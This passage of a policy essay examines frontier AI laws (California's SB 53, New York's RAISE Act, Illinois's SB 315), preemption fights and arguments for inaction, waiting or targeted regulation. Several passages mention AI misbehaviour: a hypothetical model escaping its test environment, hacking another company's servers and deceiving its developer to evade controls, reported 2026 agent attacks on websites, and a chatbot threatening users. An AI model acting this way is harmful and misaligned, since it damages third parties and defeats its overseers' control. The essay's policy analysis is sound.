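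Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. Its *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency about risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who warns of AI catastrophe, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. People worried about AI risk therefore had a formal way to take part in the discussion.

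Wiener's second bill, SB 53, set out to implement the report. Its sponsors included Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, two groups that campaign on AI safety. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the committee's own analysis. Its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), written for a September hearing, lists the removal of these audits among many changes made "to address opposition concerns". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

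| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Take reasonable precautions, keep a shutdown capability, withhold unreasonably risky models | Publish a safety protocol | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Newsom, then his expert group |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None | Opponents of the bill |
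| Companies covered | Compute threshold and $100 million training cost | Compute threshold and $100 million revenue | Compute threshold, with most duties only above $500 million revenue | Legislators who wanted to spare start-ups, then opponents |
| Loss of control that damages property but hurts nobody | Report if it raises the risk of critical harm | Report | Usually no report | Opponents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation | Opponents |
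| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and some contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Opponents |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

The September analysis doesn't match each concession to a particular opponent, and the opponents disagreed among themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the revenue test exempted small developers of dangerous models, so they can't have been the ones who wanted it raised to $500 million. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations.

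One change made the bill stricter. The July version defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the number of people to 50.

### Better targeted or weakened?

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving developers room to experiment while giving the state the information it needs. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different changes.

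Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture starts with what the public interest required, which a group of experts had set out in a public report in advance. Replacing SB 1047's technical duties with disclosure followed the experts' advice, but removing the audits went against their emphasis on independent evaluation. They had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size and suggested protecting employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law. The late amendments raised the revenue threshold and removed contractors from the whistleblower clause. These changes look like a modest case of capture within a law that the industry didn't write.

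Newsom's veto message is also hard to reconcile with the bill he later signed. He had objected that the vetoed bill covered only the largest models, but the one he signed also covers only the largest models and puts most of its duties on the richest companies. The vetoed bill's burden on developers seems to have hurt it more than its coverage did. For advocates, a politician's stated objection may be a poor guide to which amendment will win his support.

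People who preferred SB 1047 could still have been right to back the narrower SB 53. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they valued SB 1047 at 10 points and SB 53 at 3. If SB 53 had a 90% chance of becoming law, its expected value was 2.7 points. Holding out for SB 1047 would have made sense only if its chance was above 27%, and the governor who had just vetoed it had more than two years left in office.

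### An incident the law may miss

The amended definition of an incident soon mattered, because it narrowed what developers had to report. If a model under test escaped its isolated environment and broke into another company's servers, causing $5 million of damage but no injuries, the July text would have required a report, since it covered loss of control that damaged property. The final text covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, and it covers other harm only on the scale of a catastrophe. The developer would have to report the break-in only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

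Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes several similar incidents in 2026, in which AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites. Some of these attacks may have involved enough deception to fall under SB 53. Legislators had designed the law to gather evidence about such dangers, but a late concession left it unclear whether companies had to report some of the best evidence yet.

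The whistleblower clause has a similar gap, because it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A programmer on another team who noticed a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. The trade groups thought that law was enough, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics thought the late amendments had weakened safeguards they wanted. Contractors hired to attack a model in search of flaws also lost the bill's protection, though they may be the first to see a problem.

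The legislature also made these faults harder to repair. The July bill would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. Under the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend new definitions, which take effect only if legislators enact them. The biologists who wrote the first rules for genetic engineering had found that even officials with the power to revise guidelines took years to do it.

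### The first year of compliance

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is still little evidence of what it has changed. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until January 2027, and they will be anonymous and aggregated. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

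Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the law changed companies' behaviour. Anthropic wrote to legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. If so, the frameworks published in 2026 would exist without the law. Anthropic argued that competition would otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures, so the law's benefit would be in preventing those cuts. But the law allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

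*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with a dozen contributors, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Officials are still making important choices, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. The report concludes that California needs better evaluators and must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. It also shows how people move between the institutions involved. One contributor now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and another, who had also helped lead Newsom's expert group, has joined Anthropic. An adviser has gone to OpenAI. Such moves give officials and companies useful expertise, but also make it harder to tell outside steering from industry influence.

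The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, agrees that mandatory transparency should come first, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute is generally sceptical of regulation, so its support suggests that the move from technical duties to disclosure attracted people who might otherwise have opposed any law. However, the paper offers a judgement about the design without measuring safety.

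### New York follows, Illinois goes further

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. As IAPP's *The New Frontier* explains, the amendment became law in March 2026 and made New York's law largely match California's.

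The amendment removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California usually allows 15 days. The change benefited companies that wanted one set of rules and anyone who thought California's approach was better. People who preferred New York's original bill lost its strongest provision. The act takes effect in January 2027.

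Illinois then adopted the independent audits that California had dropped. Its law, SB 315, follows the other two laws but adds annual audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois adopted them less than a year after opponents had kept them out of California's law, and they will begin two years earlier than California's would have. Stigler's theory predicts that well-organised companies will outlast the public's attention, but here the companies had to win the same argument in several legislatures, and they lost it in Illinois.

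These audits will check only compliance. If a company's framework promises only to consider the results of a test, the company can consider them, release a dangerous model anyway, and still pass the audit. New York City's hiring law also showed that audits can look reassuring because companies choose what to submit. Illinois at least uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies its law covers, so they can't exempt themselves by describing their decisions differently.

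### California returns to verification

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 will make auditors register with the state, while SB 813 lets some of them apply for official recognition as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning an audit to anyone who was responsible for what is being audited while at the client company within the previous year.

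Neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit may help reduce their legal liability. Developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that these contracts can create a conflict of interest. Rules about former employees don't remove an auditor's incentive to keep the developer as a client.

It makes sense to build a good auditing profession before requiring audits, because the requirements would then be less likely to fail. Registration was due to become mandatory in 2029, but an executive order that Newsom signed nine days after the two laws moved some of their deadlines up by about a year. He also convened another group of experts.

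Their recommendations in November went much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the group proposed that the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Under the proposal, the state could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. The group also wanted companies to report more kinds of incident, which could close the gap left by the 2025 amendments.

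These proposals are closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years before presenting them, than to SB 53. They aren't law, and his term ends in January 2027, so his successor and a new legislature will decide what happens to them. The sequence of events fits two explanations. Critics of steering can reasonably see an example of what they feared, a modest law that made a larger one easier to pass. Supporters can reply that models attacked real organisations in 2026, which is the kind of evidence Newsom had asked for.

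### Colorado, Utah and the European Union

Colorado tried to regulate the uses of AI. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They postponed it to June 2026 and rewrote it the month before. The delay gave critics time to change the law, but because the original never took effect, we can't know how well it would have worked.

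In Utah, Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, much as California law already did. Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had told Utah's Senate it opposed the bill and considered it unfixable. Fiefia withdrew it, but according to Keith he plans to bring it back in the next session. The bill's narrow scope, similarity to California's law and Republican sponsor were not enough to get it through a Republican legislature when a Republican president opposed it.

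The European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay temporarily reduces the amount of regulation, and it improves the rules only if the standards turn out to be good. It doesn't cover the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. This order is somewhat reassuring in light of Laufer's model, since regulating the original developer first is the opposite of the arrangement that backfired.

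### Preemption

President Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December 2025. It sent federal lawyers to challenge the laws and threatened states' access to some federal money, a tactic the lawyer Gabe Maldoff discusses in Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois and California later passed new laws, so the order didn't stop the largest Democratic states. It may have had more effect in states like Utah, where legislators had political reasons to stay on good terms with the White House.

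Most of the public disagrees with the administration. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

The case for preemption is stronger than these numbers suggest. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) thinks a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces a costly patchwork of state rules. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. Small companies may withdraw from states whose rules they can't afford to follow.

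This argument is weaker for frontier developers, which are large and face state laws that have become more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, that companies should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The harder problem is that preemption locks in the law's content while the technology is changing. Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", criticising a clause in a proposed federal bill that would override state laws for that long.

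*Floor preemption* is a compromise in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act along these lines. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. The rewrite would improve the bill for people who fear that Congress will block stronger state laws, but it would give companies less of the uniformity that persuades many of them to accept regulation.

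If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again. The new Democratic majority in the Senate is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and neither chamber will have enough Democrats to override a veto. Trahan can probably get a stronger text through the House with only Democratic votes, but she will need Republican support to make it law.

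### When companies write the bill

In June 2026 a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published a plan for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the plan would copy recent state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. It would also strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The company was offering to accept rules it already faced in return for protection against new ones. If the state laws are good, the plan would extend them to the whole country, but it would also prevent other states from adding what the first laws left out, as Illinois did.

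Anthropic's draft caused more anger, partly because the company had shared it with lawmakers privately. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the leaked bill, which would preempt state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, such as SB 53, which Anthropic had publicly supported. The draft would also let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and make it so difficult to block a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever do it. Many people in the AI safety community objected, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

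The leak is evidence for both sides of the dispute about steering. A company that asks for regulation in public may ask for a weaker version in private, as Yandle's bootleggers would have done. But within weeks of seeing the draft, outsiders got a promise of changes. They had to know what the clauses did, because general support for "federal AI regulation" would have applied equally to the draft they wanted changed. It is not yet clear whether the rewrite will fix the main faults or only the most embarrassing ones.

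AI companies also disagree about how they should be regulated. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and Sam Altman praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal securities laws under the supervision of a government agency. An AI version without such laws or supervision would leave companies to enforce their own standards.

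### Regulation by negotiation

Without a federal statute, the government used powers that Congress had created for other purposes. In June 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic stop offering its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

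Anthropic had introduced Claude Fable 5 that month, so the government probably caused its suspension. But Ramzanali and Lenhart don't name the models in their account of the episode, and they are arguing for a new federal agency. The government's order itself would be better evidence of what it required and how much of the response was Anthropic's choice.

Their complaint is about the method, which the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call "presidential regulation" and consider less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. A developer can read SB 53 and plan for it, but can't plan for a restriction that depends on what officials think of a particular model that week. Outsiders also can't propose amendments to a private negotiation. The restrictions may have been justified, since the government sometimes has secret information about threats.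 But they show what can happen when Congress fails to act. Two companies faced stricter limits on releasing their models than SB 53 would have imposed, and the public had no part in setting them.

### Direction and amount

The table gives a rough judgement of each measure that governments adopted, changed or dropped.

| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | Change in direction | Change in amount |
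|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Disclosure instead of technical duties, then weaker checks | Up |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Closer to California's approach, with no ban on release | Up, though little for companies already following SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Outside audits restored | Up |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, not yet fully in operation | Standards for auditors | Up for auditors, hardly at all for developers |
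| Colorado's 2024 law | Rewritten in May | Unknown, since the original never applied | Delayed |
| Utah's HB 286 | Withdrawn | None | None |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Little so far | Down for now |
| Federal order against state laws | In force | None directly | Perhaps down in some states |

The 2023 commenter was largely right that people who try to improve rules end up with more of them. The campaign for SB 1047 failed, but it led to an expert report, then to SB 53, and then to similar laws in two other large states, so *dq* in the earlier formula was clearly positive. But the commenter was wrong to doubt that anyone could change what the rules said. Advocates, companies and governors repeatedly did, often by getting a single clause added or removed.

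The size and even the sign of *dv* are less certain. SB 53 is cheaper for developers than SB 1047 would have been, and probably less likely to obstruct research, but it gives the state less power to stop a dangerous model. Whether it is a better law depends on how dangerous the models are and whether SB 1047's precautions, which California never tried, would have worked. The Illinois audits in 2028 should provide the first regular outside check on whether developers follow their published plans. If the auditors never find a violation, it will be hard to tell whether developers followed their plans or the auditors missed violations.

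## Doing nothing, waiting and targeted action compared

The 2023 commenter wanted to help governments take no action on AI. Maxwell Tabarrok defended a similar view at greater length in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, and several of the main replies are in the comments. Others would rather wait for better evidence, support almost anything that slows AI, or campaign for particular provisions.

### The case for inaction

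The argument for keeping governments out of AI has four premises:

1. The AI rules that governments adopt by default do harm on average.
2. Governments understand AI less well than most of the things they regulate.
3. Advocacy increases the amount of regulation more than it improves its direction.
4. A bad rule costs more than a missing one.

Anyone who accepts all four should discourage AI regulation even if AI is very dangerous.

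Tabarrok has a low opinion of default rules because of politicians' incentives. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm live abroad or in the future, so they can't vote in the next election. Politicians have stronger reasons to protect organised groups at home and to build AI weapons before their rivals do. At the 2023 hearing where Altman testified, senators asked about royalties for local newspapers and country singers, and one suggested that Altman's warning about superhuman AI had been about jobs. Tabarrok expects governments to restrict civilian AI but race ahead with military AI, much as they restricted nuclear power but built nuclear weapons.

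Tabarrok thought no government would consider rules against AI that pursues its own goals, but within eighteen months California had enacted SB 53, which covers loss of control over a model. The military AI race is a weak objection to regulation, because a government can leave AI companies unregulated and still spend billions on AI weapons.

One commenter asked why anyone who distrusts governments for being short-sighted would rely on companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that a company's value today depends on its future. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This argument holds for damage that the owner would pay for, but shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a hypothetical company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100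 billion, but its owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion.

The record of American regulation doesn't support the premise as a general rule either, since its total measured benefits exceed its costs. Even in a field where policy has been poor on average, a particular measure can do a lot of good. Germany closed its nuclear reactors, which led to many deaths from air pollution, but its renewable energy law of 2000 helped create the mass market that made solar panels cheap. People could campaign for solar power without campaigning against nuclear power.

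### Regulating what nobody understands

The premise about ignorance is much stronger. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, and patents explain the workings of many earlier inventions. But Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the leading AI companies keep their methods secret, and that outsiders can't rebuild the largest models to experiment on them. Even the companies can't read a model's calculations well enough to predict everything it will do.

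Governments have focused on the wrong danger before. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) that authorities once feared train passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the boilers, which exploded. *Radical Optionality* gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* similarly criticizes the European Union's hope of writing lasting AI rules, because nobody can predict what abilities new models will have.

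These examples are good reasons to avoid detailed technical rules, but not to oppose a duty to tell the government what a model can do, since that duty would reduce the ignorance. They also don't show that companies should decide alone, because a developer that can't predict its own model may choose the wrong precautions too.

### Whether advocacy mostly adds rules

Tabarrok fears that advocates who frighten politicians about AI will help pass rules that have nothing to do with catastrophe. The history of SB 53 and its successors partly supports him, because the campaign for them clearly increased the amount of regulation. But the campaign also changed many clauses, so his argument depends on whether the added regulation did more harm than the better text did good.

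The effect of AI safety lobbying on other AI bills is hard to detect. Most state AI bills concern subjects like employment, children and privacy, which have their own campaigners. Those campaigners would probably have been active even if nobody had worried about losing control of AI. It would help to know whether the states where AI safety groups lobbied hardest went on to pass more unrelated AI laws, but no known study has checked.

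### Bad rules against missing rules

Whether a bad rule does more harm than no rule depends on what would happen without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Tabarrok that supporters of regulation knew it often goes wrong but wanted it because they thought a world without it was "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted this argument. He thought people who expect disaster should be especially careful not to make things worse, because their best hope is that they are mistaken. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery, which can go badly but still makes sense for a patient who will probably die without it.

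Ngo particularly feared that strict rules could lead to totalitarianism, or put governments in charge of aligning AI when companies would have done it better. As an invented example, suppose a rule removes a quarter of the existing risk of catastrophe but adds 3 percentage points of risk from a bad government. Someone who puts the existing risk at 80% would expect the total to fall to 63%, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect it to rise to 10.5%. They could therefore disagree about passing the rule even if they agreed about everything it would do. Ngo concluded that people with such different estimates might no longer be natural allies.

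Matthew Barnett added that delaying AI could mean more deaths. About 0.7% of people die each year, and very capable AI might prevent many of those deaths. For someone who cares mostly about people alive today, he argued, a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo accepted that threshold and thought a pause would easily exceed it if it came just as companies were reaching *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He guessed that such a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points or more, and thought that a one-year pause would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year one.

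The timing and length of a pause therefore matter a great deal. Barnett estimates the harm from a ten-year pause at about 7 points. If the benefit is only 1 point for the first year and 2 points for all ten, a one-year pause has a net gain of 0.3 points and a ten-year pause has a net loss of 5. The harm is smaller if AI would prevent only some deaths, and the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

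Peter Salib, a law professor, argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (2025) that critics should compare a bill with what would pass in its place, which he expected to be a worse law or none. He was answering people who accept that AI could cause disasters but oppose every bill meant to prevent them. Kevin Frazier, another legal scholar, had complained that New York's RAISE Act used vague terms, that the attorney general had too few resources to enforce it well, that there might be too few auditors, and that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Salib replied that objections of this type "would apply to literally any law".

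That comparison is right, but California's experience is some evidence against his forecast. The veto of SB 1047 led to SB 53 a year later, and people who found the first bill too burdensome can reasonably say that holding out worked. An objection that applies to every law can also be decisive against a particular one. New York City's hiring law, for example, accomplished little, mainly because of how officials defined its terms and how rarely they enforced it.

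### Waiting for evidence

Waiting differs from inaction because its supporters expect to regulate if the evidence justifies it. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) said that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. The paper came out five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had noticed that such calls were suddenly increasing and that many of the people making them were sceptical of catastrophic risk and critical of the bill.

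The seventeen researchers wanted governments to act. They asked for more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted companies to disclose more about advanced models, and suggested a registry of the most capable ones. They complained that "no solid evidence" supported the compute thresholds in American and European policy.

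Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from being gathered. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court, so some of the evidence will never exist unless companies have a duty to keep records. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a run of successes can hide a danger, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before the one that killed its crew.

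Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen process measures, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a government AI institute.

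Critics also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the seventeen researchers had business ties that their article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but neither point refutes the researchers' argument. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because by 1965 large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer. The danger of AI escaping human control is more like that of recombinant DNA in 1975, when biologists wrote precautions against a hazard they later decided they had exaggerated.

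The claim that process rules have little downside is also too broad. The National Environmental Policy Act is a process rule, and its downsides come largely from two features: a project can't begin until the agency finishes its paperwork, and opponents can sue if they think the paperwork is inadequate. A duty to publish a safety framework has neither feature if a company can release its model without waiting for approval and only the state can sue. But several of the fifteen measures could acquire these features. For example, a required outside assessment would delay a model's release if the developer had to wait for an available assessor.

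The two sides were closer on practical measures than their language suggested. Bommasani and several of his co-authors, who had called for evidence before regulation, later helped write the report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. That report led to SB 53, which requires companies to provide evidence.

People who want to wait should say what they are waiting for. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match possible discoveries about AI to responses, so that people who disagree about the future could agree in advance on what to do. Casper and colleagues found this plan too vague to complete. Unless somebody makes it specific, a sceptic can always ask for one more study, and waiting will be hard to distinguish from doing nothing.

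### Supporting almost anything that slows AI

Some people want heavy regulation because they expect it to slow AI development. If AI is advancing faster than researchers can learn to align it, copyright suits, privacy rules and limits on data centres might all give researchers more time, even if these measures were meant to do something else. Supporters of this approach don't have to predict which measure will work. A related argument is that existing law was never designed to make AI safe, so a new rule chosen at random is about as likely to help as to harm.

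Barnett argued against this strategy in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022), written when artists were organising against AI-generated images. Progress in AI depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and blocking any one of them changes the kind of AI companies build. If copyright law confined developers to old books in the public domain, they might lose data that would help teach a model present-day human values. Barnett also worried that an agency created to protect jobs would hire people who care about jobs, and that they would be hard to replace later with people who care about preventing extinction.

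Barnett's critics replied that he had not shown such a law would hurt alignment research more than capabilities research. One of them doubted that Congress would ever rewrite copyright law so drastically. The same critic pointed out that people could use AI-generated images for harassment and blackmail, which is a reason to restrict them whatever the effect on alignment. Barnett agreed that he wasn't asking people to avoid the artists altogether, only to judge the policies they proposed.

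One comment included a model of how a limit on computing power could go wrong. In the model's invented units, an efficient but unsafe method of building very powerful AI needs 100 units of computing power, a safe method needs 150, and today's crude methods would need 300.

| Limit on computing power | What developers can build |
|---|---|
| 80 | No very powerful AI |
| 120 | Only unsafe AI, by the efficient method |
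| 200 | Safe AI, or unsafe AI by the efficient method |
| None | Any of these, including unsafe AI by crude methods |

A limit of 200 is useful because it blocks the crude methods, which need no new theory. A limit of 80 gives people more time, but if the government later raises it gradually, developers will be able to build unsafe AI before they can build safe AI. Nobody knows whether the real quantities fall in this order, and the commenter considered the overall conclusion uncertain. Still, the model shows that more restriction can be worse than less, and that how a government lifts a restriction also matters.

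Barnett made an exception for people who expected very powerful AI within five years, for whom badly designed rules might be the only ones available in time. More people can now claim that exception. In a November 2026 episode for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, Rob Wiblin cited growing evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. He wants governments to slow development while models are near human level, so that companies have time to test the models and improve their alignment methods. A copyright law would not meet this demand for a slowdown at a specific time.

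A better argument for blunt measures is that companies would find it harder to bend a simple demand to their own benefit than a complicated one. Kokotajlo saw this as the one attraction of a pause, though he supported more refined proposals. The late changes to SB 53 give the argument some support. Opponents could narrow the definition of an incident with a few words that hardly any voter would notice, whereas voters would notice the removal of a ban on training. But a simple demand still needs definitions once it becomes a bill, and the same lobbyists will suggest them.

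### Whether weak rules lead to strong ones

Many supporters of strict regulation also back weak laws as a first step. A disclosure law gives officials experience, reveals incidents that may alarm the public, and brings together a coalition that can ask for more. But it can also convince legislators that they have dealt with the problem. Campaigners who spend a year on a weak bill may have less time for a strong one, although publicly endorsing someone else's bill takes little time.

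Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals through *foot-in-the-door* experiments, which test whether a person who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, combined many of these experiments and found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. A legislature has elections, lobbyists and changing members, so even a reliable effect in individuals would be weak evidence about laws.

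The historical evidence is also mixed. Congress followed its weak steamboat law of 1838 with a stronger one in 1852, and its drug law of 1938 with a much stronger one in 1962. In both cases, deadly disasters occurred between the two laws and may explain the stronger law better than the earlier one does. The rules for recombinant DNA became looser when the feared epidemic did not occur. This suggests that whether stricter rules follow a weak law depends more on later events than on the law itself, although an existing law gives legislators something to amend when they decide to act.

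California's experts proposed much stricter standards a year after SB 53 became law, but by then AI agents had attacked real organisations. Illinois required audits without first passing a weaker law, though it could copy most of its text from California. A fair test would compare similar states that did and didn't adopt an early law and then faced the same incidents. There are too few frontier laws to make that comparison yet.

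Critics of regulation fear that disclosure laws will lead to stricter rules, which is what supporters hope for. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people. That is too optimistic, because a weak law also creates auditors and consultants who profit from a stronger one. But the fact that the public might not like what it learns is not a good enough reason to oppose a disclosure law.

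### Asking for information first

Targeted action means making rules smaller, conditional or temporary to avoid large mistakes. A common first request is for information. Kokotajlo said he would ask for specific disclosures rather than call for more AI regulation in general. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that none of them could build AGI in secret. They would also have to publish what goals and limits their models are supposed to have and why they believe the training worked, so that everyone could see if a company had only poor reasons.

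Hadfield proposes a confidential register instead. Before offering a frontier model in a country, a developer would tell the government the model's size, what data it was trained on, what tests it had been given and what dangers the developer knew about. The model wouldn't have to pass any test. The burden could be small. *Radical Optionality* estimates that an American reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and abandoned under President Trump, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

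Another invented example shows the advantage of asking first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous enough to need a strict rule. The rule does 10 points of good if it is needed and 6 points of harm if it isn't. A reporting duty imposes a burden of 0.2 points and indicates, with some accuracy, whether the danger is real. Legislators then pass the strict rule only if the reports indicate danger.

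| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
| Strict rule immediately | −1.2 |
| Reports that are right 80% of the time, and legislators always act on a warning | 1.36 |
| The same reports, but legislators act on only half of the warnings | 0.58 |
| Reports that are right 60% of the time, and legislators always act on a warning | −0.08 |

Regulators can turn intervention from a bad bet into a good one by requiring companies to report first, but only if the reports are accurate and somebody acts on them. If the first clear warning is the catastrophe itself, the reporting duty adds a small burden and achieves nothing. Companies can also file reports that reveal little, and a short-staffed office may not read them.

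In Hadfield's proposal, a register would provide information and also let the government stop a model's use by suspending its registration, because businesses would have to check that a model is registered before buying access to it. She sees this as a useful emergency switch. Tabarrok's readers might see it as a licensing system ready for an official to turn on. A legislature could partly address that concern by stating in the law what evidence justifies a suspension and how soon a court must review it.

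### Trigger rules

Companies' own safety policies already contain many trigger rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". For example, if tests find that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security and monitoring. People who disagree about whether this will happen can still agree on the rule, and it imposes little burden if the worry proves unfounded.

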